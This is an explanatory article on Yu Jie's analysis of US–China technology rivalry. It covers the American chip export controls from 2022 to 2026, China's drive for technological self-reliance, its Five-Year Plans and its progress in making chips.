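# Yu Jie on US–China Technology Rivalry, Chip Export Controls and Decoupling

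## Who Yu Jie is and what the chip controls do

Yu Jie (喻潔) is Senior Research Fellow on China at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. She studies how politics and economics inside China shape the country's dealings with the rest of the world, and she writes about the technology rivalry between China and the United States mainly as it looks from Beijing. Much of that rivalry runs through export controls, the rules that forbid selling listed goods, software or services abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the US government has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make such chips, out of China. Beijing has answered with export controls on minerals and with a long campaign to make key technologies at home. (The dissident writer Yu Jie, 余杰, is a different person.)

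Yu came to the subject partly through business. According to her official Chatham House biography, *Yu Jie*, she worked from 2009 to 2011 in the London office of the management consultancy Roland Berger, where she specialised in Chinese state-owned companies investing in Europe and in market-entry strategies for European multinationals. From 2011 to 2018 she headed China Foresight at LSE IDEAS, a foreign-policy think tank at the London School of Economics, where she is still an Associate Fellow. She has given evidence on China's foreign affairs to several UK parliamentary committees.

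She also advises FTSE 100 companies and large financial institutions on China, and regularly briefs senior policymakers from G20 governments. The biography does not name the firms. Companies with money in China tend to prefer open trade, and their advisers will hear their concerns more often than those of Pentagon planners. This is a good reason to check her claims against official texts and people who have other clients, though it is not evidence that the work has biased her conclusions.

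### Why the chips matter and where they come from

A large AI model is too big for one processor, so engineers train it by splitting the arithmetic across thousands of chips that work at the same time and constantly swap results. Each chip needs to calculate quickly and pass data quickly to its neighbours. "Advanced chips" are processors that do both well, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips. Governments care about them because they expect AI to matter greatly for military and economic strength. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the 2022 US export controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, attributes this belief to the top leaders of the United States and China, including Xi Jinping.

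In 2022 China needed foreign help at nearly every stage of making such a chip. The best designs were American, and Nvidia alone had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, by a brokerage estimate that CSIS quotes. Nvidia's hold came partly from CUDA, its platform for writing AI code. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve again many hard problems that CUDA already solves. A Chinese firm that wanted to design a rival chip needed electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out billions of transistors. Three companies with most of their staff in the United States led that market.

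Chinese companies that designed advanced chips had them made abroad, especially in Taiwan, because Chinese manufacturing lagged behind. The industry labels generations of manufacturing technology in nanometres, and smaller numbers are more advanced. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel.

SMIC's own factories ran on American machines, as did every other advanced chip factory in the world. Buying the machine is only the start, because the supplier's engineers keep coming back to advise, troubleshoot and repair. An input like this is a chokepoint: so few firms supply it that whoever controls them can halt a buyer's production. CSIS judged chipmaking equipment and its components to be the most durable American chokepoint of all, since a Chinese toolmaker without US parts would have to repeat about seven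 decades of accumulated work. (Dutch and Japanese firms make indispensable machines too, so Washington could not hold this chokepoint entirely alone.)

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. Its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military and human-rights reasons for the restrictions. The bureau wrote that China's armed forces use advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, plan operations and run autonomous systems, and that the Chinese state uses AI to monitor its citizens.

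The bureau restricted sales to all of China because military buyers had evaded narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres. The centres bought them through shell companies and, according to CSIS, went on building world-leading supercomputers with them. Beijing also had a policy of "military-civil fusion", meant to give the armed forces the best commercial technology. By 2022 American officials had stopped trying to distinguish military from civilian customers.

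The first part of the package restricts the chips themselves. According to CSIS's summary, the rule covered a chip only if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This excluded the processors in game consoles, but it also let designers avoid the rule by slowing a chip's connections. Sellers needed a licence for chips that met both conditions, and the bureau would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it was expected to refuse them. The restriction applied to any buyer operating in China, even an American company with a data centre there.

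Critics had argued for weeks, since news of the chip restrictions on Nvidia and AMD came out on 1 September, that a ban on sales alone would help Chinese chip designers. Those designers had never been able to win customers from Nvidia, and a ban would give them both the customers and the revenue that a challenger needs. CSIS accepts this reasoning but replies that the rest of the package was meant to stop Chinese firms from making the replacement chips.

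So the bureau also restricted chipmaking equipment. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sets the thresholds by what a factory in China produces:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, or working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
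- NAND, or storage memory, with 128 layers or more

The bureau presumes it will deny licences for Chinese-owned factories above any of these thresholds, but decides case by case for multinational-owned factories. It also required licences for items that would help China build its own chipmaking machines. At factories that already made such chips, the restrictions also covered older, more ordinary equipment, and CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line out of business.

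The bureau also required "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. Earlier limits of this kind generally applied only when the person knew that the work would serve a forbidden purpose, such as a missile programme. The bureau dropped that condition for the most advanced chips, arguing that military-civil fusion had made such knowledge hard to obtain.

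The controls also cover goods made outside the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, if a factory in Taiwan or South Korea uses US software or machines to make a chip, the bureau can require a licence for that chip as if it were exported from the United States. Because every advanced factory uses US machines, the bureau could stop any manufacturer in the world from making high-end AI chips for a Chinese designer. It applied a broader version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, the register of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive US technology.

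The equipment limits took effect at once, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and the chip limits on 21 October. A temporary licence let some manufacturing in China continue if the goods were for use outside China.

Biden administration officials described their approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. The phrase fairly described the range of goods controlled in 2022, since most chips stayed legal to sell, but it understated the aim. Earlier US policy had tried to keep American industry two generations ahead of China's. CSIS thought the new rules were meant to push Chinese capability below its existing level, though it added that this was "not a policy of decoupling (yet)". Decoupling is the separation of two economies or of their technology sectors. Beijing calls American policy containment, a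 strategy of limiting a rival's power. The Biden administration denied this, but the American law firm Covington used the same word. Its *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) described the rules as a "new approach to technology containment" and traced it to a speech by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, three weeks earlier.

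### From the 2023 tightening to the Busan truce

In October 2023, the bureau revised the package in three rules, covering chips, chipmaking equipment and additions to the Entity List. The new chip rule took effect on 16 November and kept the strict licensing requirements for all of China, according to the National Law Review. The bureau also extended the controls to more products and countries, and added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

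In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further controls on chipmaking equipment and foreign-made goods. In January 2025, at the very end of Biden's term, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

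**April 2025 to January 2026.** In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the earlier limits, and sales stopped. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, moved a group of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger product than the H20, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments of a product to China and Macau, set at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that forbidden users cannot reach the chips remotely.

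This was a real retreat from the 2022 position, because the bureau no longer presumes it will refuse, though it may still do so after a case-by-case review.

In September and October 2025 the two governments came close to a much wider break. On 30 September the bureau published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 9 October China announced far-reaching export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It had already begun requiring export licenses for some of them in April, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

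Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. According to the summary that introduces ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), Washington would suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year, and Beijing would do the same with its October package. These were each side's newest and broadest measures. The rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in force.

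### The end of the truce year and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China extended their truce, which was due to expire in November 2026, by two months. Trump and Xi agreed to this in Washington in September, as China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China announced a matching extension on 9 November, which covers certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

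A week later Washington tightened the chip controls again. Export rules had mostly governed where chips physically went, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an end to such rentals. According to the release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau issued it.

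*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security filed on 16 November and that took effect on the 19th. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's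 work across them. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), American officials cited a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to take "necessary measures". By this point the controls cover third countries and rented computing time as well as goods, so the description "small yard" is hard to defend, even though the January rule had loosened some restrictions.

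On the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a hug and mutual praise, but no change in the disputes over AI chips and export controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on basic safety guardrails for AI and on keeping the truce. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. These accounts can both be right, since AI safety guardrails need not involve trade. The new chip rule stood and the truce was still due to end in January, so the meeting seems to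 have changed nothing about the controls.

China did make one concession afterwards. On 24 November its commerce ministry extended a separate suspension, also dating from November 2025, of its near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Wang (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, gives the new end date as 27 January 2027, seventeen days after the main truce ends. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before either date, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

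## How Beijing reads US technology restrictions

About seventeen months before the October 2022 chip rules, Yu described a Chinese leadership that was preparing for something like them. She spoke on an online Chatham House panel, *US-China Tech Decoupling and the Global Implications*, with Fred Hu, founder of the investment firm Primavera Capital, and James Kynge, then the Financial Times's Global China Editor. Kynge mentioned a Nikkei Asia article from "this week" that CNAS's *US-China tech war* (2021) dates to 5 May, so the panel probably took place in the week of 3 May 2021.

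### The 14th Five-Year Plan

Yu's main evidence was the 14th Five-Year Plan, which set out the Chinese state's economic priorities for 2021 to 2025. She said Western media had reported Beijing's confidence after its quick recovery from the pandemic but missed the other half of its message, that China faced a precarious international environment. By her count, the plan used the word "innovation" 47 times and never mentioned the United States, yet she read it as a "survival guide" for withstanding American pressure. Party leaders expected foreign hostility to continue and supply chains to break, so they wanted a technology supply chain under Chinese control. She described this as "not exactly a decoupling" but a response to "perhaps the worst to come".

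The word counts are weak evidence for this. Chinese leaders often avoided naming the United States in those years, so its absence from the plan is unsurprising and doesn't show that the plan was implicitly about it. A country with rising wages has its own reasons to talk about innovation. One that Yu gave is that Beijing wants China to stop being a "labour-intensive global assembly line" by 2035.

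*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese technology policy, provides better support. It compares Xi's speeches on the 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans. He connected national security with technology once in the 2015 speech, and in the 2020 speech he called security "a prerequisite for development".

Yu also noted that the plan promised rich rewards to people who brought cutting-edge technology back to China, which she called an open invitation to Chinese engineers in Silicon Valley ("very much un-socialist as it sounds"). Semiconductor companies, she added, made up a quarter of new listings on Shanghai's Nasdaq-style market. She didn't expect quick results, since a whole chip supply chain takes time to build. She also thought Biden would continue Trump's technology policy. She was right, though Biden's 2022 rules went much further than Trump's had.

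### Technical standards

Another part of Beijing's preparation, in Yu's account, was to write more of the world's technical standards, the agreed specifications that let, for example, a phone and a mast from different makers exchange signals. She had made this argument at length in a chapter she wrote alone for *US–China Strategic Competition* (2019), by Schneider-Petsinger, Wang and colleagues.

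Yu argues that setting technical standards, though it looks like neutral engineering work, determines who writes the rules and who pays to switch to them. A company can set a standard through the market, by selling so widely that everyone else has to adapt to its product, as Microsoft did with Windows. It can also go through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose members vote on proposed specifications. China has tried both: Huawei took the market route with cheap 5G equipment, while a Chinese specification for connecting smart devices won formal international approval. By 2021 a Chinese national headed the International Telecommunication Union, where a working group had begun to discuss 6G. Yu connects these efforts with what Xi calls "discursive power", the ability to shape an international agenda from the beginning.

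Standards could give Beijing some leverage of its own by making foreign companies depend on Chinese patents, but they can't replace a missing chipmaking machine.

In 2019, Yu argued that Chinese companies had mostly followed the international rules, and had learned them so well that they might have an edge over American rivals. But she thought Beijing's heavy-handed interventions had lost it the trust of the countries it needed to persuade, and that it was unclear whether state support would ever deliver self-sufficiency. She also criticized American policymakers for treating technology as a fixed object that they could block, which she wrote had "inadvertently emboldened" Beijing to become more self-sufficient. She has made versions of this last argument ever since.

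### Who began the split

Hu and Kynge disagreed about which government had started it. Hu said Washington had forced China to act, because China was the world's largest buyer of semiconductors and Washington could cut off a Chinese company's supply at any moment by adding it to the Entity List. He compared China to an oil importer that depends on the Middle East, and saw Beijing's policy as defensive because any country in that position would want some production at home.

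Kynge agreed that the United States was acting partly out of fear of losing its lead, but he thought China had moved first. In 2015 Beijing had drawn up Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that set out, for each key sector, how Chinese producers should rely less on foreigners and take market share from them. Kynge avoids the word "decoupling" as too definite and prefers "bifurcation", meaning a partial split of supply chains between a US-led group and China.

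Hu's firm invests in China, and he sat on the board of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. He stood to lose money from a US–China split and had reason to blame Washington for it, but his argument can still be checked against the dates.

Kynge's most vivid evidence was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of memory chips. Citing the Nikkei article, he said that 800 people there worked full time on removing foreign suppliers, even those that made screws. YMTC denied the report within a week, according to Che, in *China's top memory chip maker YMTC denies report*, but the denial is weak evidence because a company that feared American sanctions would have denied the report whether or not it was true. The article itself, in KrASIA's *US-China tech war*, weakens Kynge's case more. The 800 included staff from YMTC's local suppliers, the review had been running for two years,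 and its aim was to find Chinese "or, at least, non-US" replacements. The review therefore began in about 2019, after Washington had started to cut off Chinese technology companies, and it singled out American suppliers, which looks like the reaction Hu described.

Made in China 2025 is better evidence for Kynge's view, because it came three years before the first of those cut-offs. Beijing had already been promoting home-grown innovation since a 2006 programme, as Yu noted in her 2019 chapter. But Tan and colleagues find that until about 2013 it pursued that goal largely through foreign investment and joint research, which they don't count as a retreat from the world.

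Kynge is therefore right that Beijing planned to displace foreign suppliers before Washington began cutting them off, and Hu is right that American action made the plan urgent. Yu declined to assign blame during the panel. Three years later she wrote that China had promoted self-reliance for at least a decade and had intensified the effort in response to restrictions under Trump and Biden, which is probably the best short answer to the dispute.

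### The 2024 paper

That sentence comes from *China 'under siege'* (Yu 2024), her longest treatment of the subject. In it she examines how far China's political elite has changed its view of the United States, what caused the change, and who now shapes policy. The technology contest is only part of one chapter; Taiwan, the South China Sea and Ukraine take up much of the rest.

Yu draws on recent publications by leading Chinese strategists, official remarks, state-media editorials and private conversations with Chinese and Western experts. She studies the academics, policy experts, former officials and ex-military figures who advise the leadership, a group she calls the strategic community. Xi has moved foreign policy decisions from the ministries to the top of the Communist Party, but Yu argues that he and his colleagues still need expert advice and that it affects what they do.

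By Yu's account, Xi was triumphant in 2019 and believed that global power was moving towards China. In December 2020 He Yiting, an adviser to Xi on party ideology, warned in the People's Daily that the world outside was becoming more difficult. Xi and Chen Yixin, a senior party official, then spoke of "three severe shocks": the pandemic, recession at home and economic competition with the United States. At the party congress of October 2022 Xi dropped the phrase "new type of great power relations", an old formula for avoiding conflict with Washington. In March 2023 he accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Yu says this was the first time he had openly named the United States as the leader of an effort to contain China.

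This came years after American opinion had turned because Chinese elites had not expected Trump's approach to last beyond 2020, Yu told The Diplomat in *What China's Strategists Think About China-US Relations*. They had hoped Biden would be softer, but he disappointed them.

Yu's own footnotes complicate this account. Her source for the "three severe shocks" dates from 22 January 2021, two days after Biden took office and more than a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, which she says did most to darken Xi's outlook in 2021 and 2022. At least some senior officials were therefore pessimistic before Biden could have disappointed them.

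In the paper's best-known part, Yu divides Chinese strategists into three groups by their views of American decline. The "international pessimists" are pessimistic about China's chances of overtaking the United States. They travel to the West often and tell the leadership that American power will last. One of them, Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, argues that the United States is declining only in relative terms, and perhaps not in the way that China expects. The "cautious optimists" mostly work at government-affiliated think tanks. They see a steady American decline, caused partly by political polarisation, and hope that the two countries can coexist while competing. The "ultra optimists" are sure that China will win, though most of them are not specialists on the United States. They include Zhang Weiwei of Fudan University, who has millions of followers on social media and lectured the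 Politburo on China's communications strategy in 2021.

Someone who expects the United States to fade can wait out the chip controls, while someone who expects American power to last has to plan for decades without the best foreign machines. Yu doesn't make this connection herself, and she finds it hard to say which school is winning. She concludes that all three influence policy and that Beijing eases or raises tensions according to its needs at the time. She may well be right, but then nobody can use the three schools to predict what Beijing will do next.

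### What the strategists want done about the controls

Yu begins her section on economic security by noting that Chinese officials, who used to call trade the "stabilizer" of relations with the United States, have quietly dropped the idea. China's strategic community now largely believes that Washington wants to cut off the country's access to future technologies and stall its development.

The bluntest criticism came from Cui Tiankai, who was China's ambassador in Washington for eight years. He said the Americans behind "small yard, high fence" were "looking at the sky from the bottom of a well", a Chinese idiom for people who mistake their own narrow view for the whole world. His complaint about American judgement leaves open what China should do.

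Li Wei, who directs the Center for American Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, accepts that the American effort to slow China's progress is a severe challenge, but he doesn't think more self-reliance is enough. He compares the contest with the US–Soviet arms race and warns that a country can't innovate in economic isolation or by state direction alone. It also needs talented people who move across borders and investment that follows the market. He advises balancing government-led and market-led innovation.

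Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, one of Yu's "pessimists", said much the same at the paper's launch meeting in July 2024, according to the news site Domino Theory. He described self-reliance as a precaution against a "worst case scenario" in which the United States decoupled completely, but said there was "no way" for Chinese industry to reach high levels of innovation if it were fully cut off from the most developed countries. Beijing was still working out how to balance security and innovation.

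Some nationalist commentators want retaliation. Yu reports two other proposals from within the strategic community:

- **Wider supply networks.** China would build up trade and supplies of critical materials with other regions, so that the United States could not isolate it.
- **A balance of state and private money.** State-owned companies and private ones would share the investment in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

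By 2024 Beijing was already carrying out the first proposal, which suited the leadership's existing direction. Yu notes that the second ran against the state-led system Xi had built, and she reports no progress on it. This makes it harder to accept her view that the experts still have a perceptible effect on policy. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that advisers have more influence over the means than over Xi's basic preference for state control.

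### American pressure or domestic politics?

Yu calls the hardening of China's approach "a direct result" of American containment, along with China's own economic downturn, and says that US restrictions intensified the push for self-reliance. These claims are at first hard to reconcile with her view that domestic politics, long-term prosperity and national survival influence how Beijing deals with Washington more than American policy does.

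Domestic priorities and American restrictions can both help explain China's push for technological self-reliance. The party needs economic growth to stay legitimate, and Xi values security and state control, which may explain why Beijing wants self-reliance at all. American restrictions may explain why the effort sped up when it did. Yu calls the result a "reactive cycle", in which each government's precautions alarm the other.

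Yu's ranking of domestic needs and American pressure is harder to defend. She never examines a case in which the two called for different policies, and only such a case could show which is stronger. Her categories also overlap. "National survival" is a domestic goal, but leaders worry about it more when a foreign power is cutting off their country's chip supply.

Tan and colleagues come closer to a test. They collected 482,220 articles published in Chinese official newspapers between 2005 and 2021 with "technology", "innovation" or "science and technology" in the title. They then tracked two groups of words month by month, one about network and data security and the other about decoupling, which included "chokepoint" and "self-reliance".

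Use of the security words rose sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American technology companies helped their government to spy. Use of the decoupling words began rising quickly in April 2018, when Washington barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying essential American chips. Before then, decoupling had been only an occasional concern, mainly in security-focused publications. Afterwards the words spread to general, economic and industry newspapers, while mentions of "international cooperation" levelled off and declined.

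The vocabulary did not change as soon as Xi became party leader in November 2012. In March 2013 he was still urging officials to expand exchanges with foreign technology, and he began to speak regularly of network security only after the Snowden leaks. This timing suggests that he would not have taken China this way without the American shocks. Tan and colleagues think that those shocks and his campaign for "national rejuvenation" reinforced each other.

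Their explanation also helps with Yu's puzzle. Chinese agencies had long disagreed about foreign technology. The commerce and foreign ministries tended to favour openness, while the army and the main planning agency worried more about security. After a shock from abroad, the leadership had a vivid example it could use to rally everyone. On this account, American pressure worked by strengthening one side of an existing domestic argument, so it makes little sense to ask whether American pressure or domestic politics matters more.

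The study does not fully match Yu's account, because it finds loud alarm about chokepoints in 2018 and 2019, when she describes Xi as most triumphant. He may have believed both that history was on China's side and that its chip supply was in danger. If so, the turn in technology policy came before the wider pessimism about the United States, and her timeline from 2019 to 2023 starts too late to explain it.

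Tan and colleagues counted words, and a rise after an event doesn't prove that the event caused it. A research assistant chose the words from People's Daily articles, which may have favoured terms already in fashion. The data end in 2021, so they don't cover Beijing's reaction to the much harsher controls of October 2022. They also don't include a period when the US substantially eased its restrictions. If Beijing kept pushing self-reliance just as hard after such easing, that would support Yu's ranking.

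Yu's method has different weaknesses. She concedes that the Chinese system is most opaque in foreign affairs and that advisers have grown warier of dissent, so published articles show what an expert could safely print. Private conversations may be franker, but her interviewees in Beijing spoke anonymously, and readers can't judge how close they were to a decision. A strategist who talks to a well-connected researcher from London may also want to send a message. When an expert's proposal matches policy, he may have shaped the policy or may only be defending it, and Yu does not trace any decision on chips to a particular piece of advice.

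Official newspapers are also limited as evidence, since they print what the party wants officials and the public to hear. Tan and colleagues' strongest evidence is therefore what the leadership did. In 2014 it set up a group on network security chaired by Xi, and in 2023 it created a party commission to oversee science and technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, justified the 2023 reorganisation partly by citing "external containment and suppression".

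## The 15th Five-Year Plan and the effects on AI

In *China’s Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, Yu (2025) presents the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) as a break with every plan since Deng Xiaoping's reforms began in 1978. Those plans put growth first, but she argues that this one ranks economic security equally with prosperity. Her article covers the framework that party leaders published in October 2025. In March 2026, after the legislature's annual session, she wrote in Chatham House's *China’s Five Year Plan commits to economic resilience* (2026) that resilience and self-reliance were "not temporary responses to pressure but long-term strategic choices".

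Yu argues that Chinese policymakers have gradually lost faith over a decade in globalisation, which once drove the country's growth. The pandemic, foreign wars and technology restrictions convinced them that foreign supplies could fail. She expected the war then under way in the Gulf to strengthen that belief, since China imports more energy than any other country.

"Break" is too strong a word, though, because economic development is still the "central task" in the plan's framework, the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), and Xi had already called security a prerequisite for development in 2020. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, sees the plan as the culmination of a decade-long project to join economic planning to security. Yu also connects the leaders' talk of "even dangerous storms" with Trump's tariff war, but Xi had used the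 same phrase at the party congress in October 2022. The status of self-reliance did change in 2025. According to Sylvia Ma, in *China sets ‘technological self-reliance’ as a key goal*, party leaders had not made it a major goal of a five-year plan for at least a decade.

Yu's claim that the policy will last has better support. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) report in *Semiconductors* that in November 2025, just after the Busan truce, Beijing began requiring state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. They also find Chinese analysts saying that the country would stay on course even if Washington relaxed its controls. Washington did relax them in January 2026, when it opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200, and two months later Beijing adopted a plan that still gave priority to Chinese-made chips. Yu's 2024 paper lacked a case like this, but it is a weak test because the easing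 was small and came three months after party leaders had settled the plan's direction.

### How the state directs capital

Yu highlights a phrase in the framework that she translates as "new national system". She defines it as stronger central control over the country's resources and capital, to direct them to strategically important sectors. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the adopted text, describes how the system is meant to work.

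The government first chooses the technologies. Integrated circuits head the list, followed by machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It authorises "unconventional measures" for all of them. It then opens projects to competition. It may pay with prizes or reimburse a team after the work succeeds, and companies that lead projects get more freedom to choose a technical route and distribute the money.

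Much of the money comes from provincial and city governments, which invest in chip companies through "guidance funds", as venture capitalists would. The central government later consolidates the successful companies into national champions. Chang calls this "market-driven but state-commanded". Yu's definition therefore describes who sets the goals better than how companies are funded. Some strategists in her 2024 paper wanted state and private companies to share the investment. That has partly happened, although the state still picks the sectors.

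Yu's most quoted point about the plan is that a great power needs openness but also "the ability to close the gates when necessary". She means that a country that makes its own chips, food and energy can carry on when foreigners cut it off, and that a country with a near-monopoly over critical minerals can cut off others. The image of the gates is Yu's. The nearest official wording is a promise to "continuously strengthen competitive advantages in rare earths, rare metals, and superhard materials", which Beijing has put under export controls.

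The plan also has a long section on opening the economy further. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, calls this "self-directed opening", meaning that China would engage with foreigners where it gains technology or markets on its own terms. This fits Yu's image of a gate, which can be opened as well as closed.

### Jobs, incomes and the official targets

Yu worries most that the plan will leave ordinary households behind. Advanced manufacturing needs a lot of capital and relatively few workers. Property, construction and low-cost manufacturing used to take on millions of workers, but they no longer grow as they did. Young graduates struggle to find work that matches their skills, and weak incomes hold back consumption. She thinks leaving households behind could eventually threaten the Communist Party's authority.

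Yu gives no unemployment figures. In *Report on the Work of the Government*, Premier Li (2026) put average urban unemployment at 5.2 percent for 2025 and counted 12.67 million new urban jobs. Those figures cover workers of all ages, so they are a poor guide to graduate employment. But Li also conceded that people were finding it harder to get jobs and earn more, which supports Yu's point.

Li's report also contradicts Yu's December statement that Beijing was avoiding Western-style stimulus such as consumer subsidies. The government had been subsidising households that traded in old goods for new ones, and Li credited these programmes with more than 2.6 trillion yuan of sales in 2025. He set aside another 250 billion yuan for them in 2026.

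Yu's March comment also needs checking against the official targets:

| Target | Yu's wording | Official text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Up "around 7 per cent in the next five years" compared with 2021–2025 | Growth of more than 7 percent a year, after inflation |
| Digital economy | 12.5 percent of GDP | "Core" digital industries to reach 12.5 percent of GDP by 2030, from about 10.5 percent |
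| Economic growth | 4.5–5 percent | 4.5–5 percent for 2026 only, with no figure for the five years |

China spent 3.92 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). Growth of 7 percent a year would raise that by about 40 percent, to roughly 5.5 trillion yuan in 2030 at 2025 prices. Yu's sentence, read literally, instead compares one five-year total with the next. Since spending grew by about 10 percent a year in the earlier period, a total only 7 percent higher would mean spending less per year, on average, than in 2025.

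Even the correct figure is less ambitious than it looks. Li described it as the same target as in the previous plan, which actual spending comfortably exceeded, so the government could meet it even if research spending grew more slowly. The plan also classes its research and digital targets as "anticipatory" rather than "binding".

Yu reports that China's 2026 growth target is the lowest since the published record began in the 1990s. In December she had estimated that China needed to grow around 5 percent a year to reach its 2035 income goal, so the target for the plan's first year is at or just below the rate she thought necessary.

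Yu writes about AI with the same concern for work. She describes AI Plus, the programme to use AI across industry, services and government, as a possible source of jobs for AI engineers, data specialists and content creators, and asks whether young people trained for property and service work could do those jobs. The plan's examples include managing power grids, breeding crops, helping local clinics with diagnosis and using robots in sectors that lack workers. The government also promises to strengthen AI's "employment-creating potential", but Yu found that the official summary gave little detail about how.

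Yu writes about AI mainly in terms of industrial policy and jobs. In these two articles she doesn't compare Chinese models with American ones, estimate China's computing power or judge whether the chip controls have slowed its AI companies. The evidence on those questions comes from other people.

### Which chips China can make

Semiconductors are the only one of the ten priority sectors in Made in China 2025 where the government missed its targets, according to Duchâtel. Results differed greatly between types of chip.

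China does best with the older, "mature" chips found in cars and household appliances, and its companies are close to dominating their production. It has also succeeded in ordinary memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, describes a boom at CXMT, which makes DRAM, and at YMTC, which makes storage memory and was replacing its American suppliers in 2021. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reported for the state-run Global Times that CXMT had announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September.

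AI processors are harder. Huawei, the telecoms company that now leads Chinese AI chip design, plans to sell its Ascend 960 in 2027, and Ma reports that one version should be ready nine months early. The Ascend 960 will still trail Nvidia's best products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei partly compensates by connecting many processors into large clusters, so customers use more chips to do the same work.

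Those processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the processor to deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Downing reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. Huawei ships what it calls its own HBM but hasn't named a supplier, so outsiders can't tell how far this reduces the dependence on foreign HBM.

Chinese chipmakers raised the prices of new AI processors by as much as 50 percent in two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). The Russian trade-press report attributes the increases to the soaring cost of memory from global producers.

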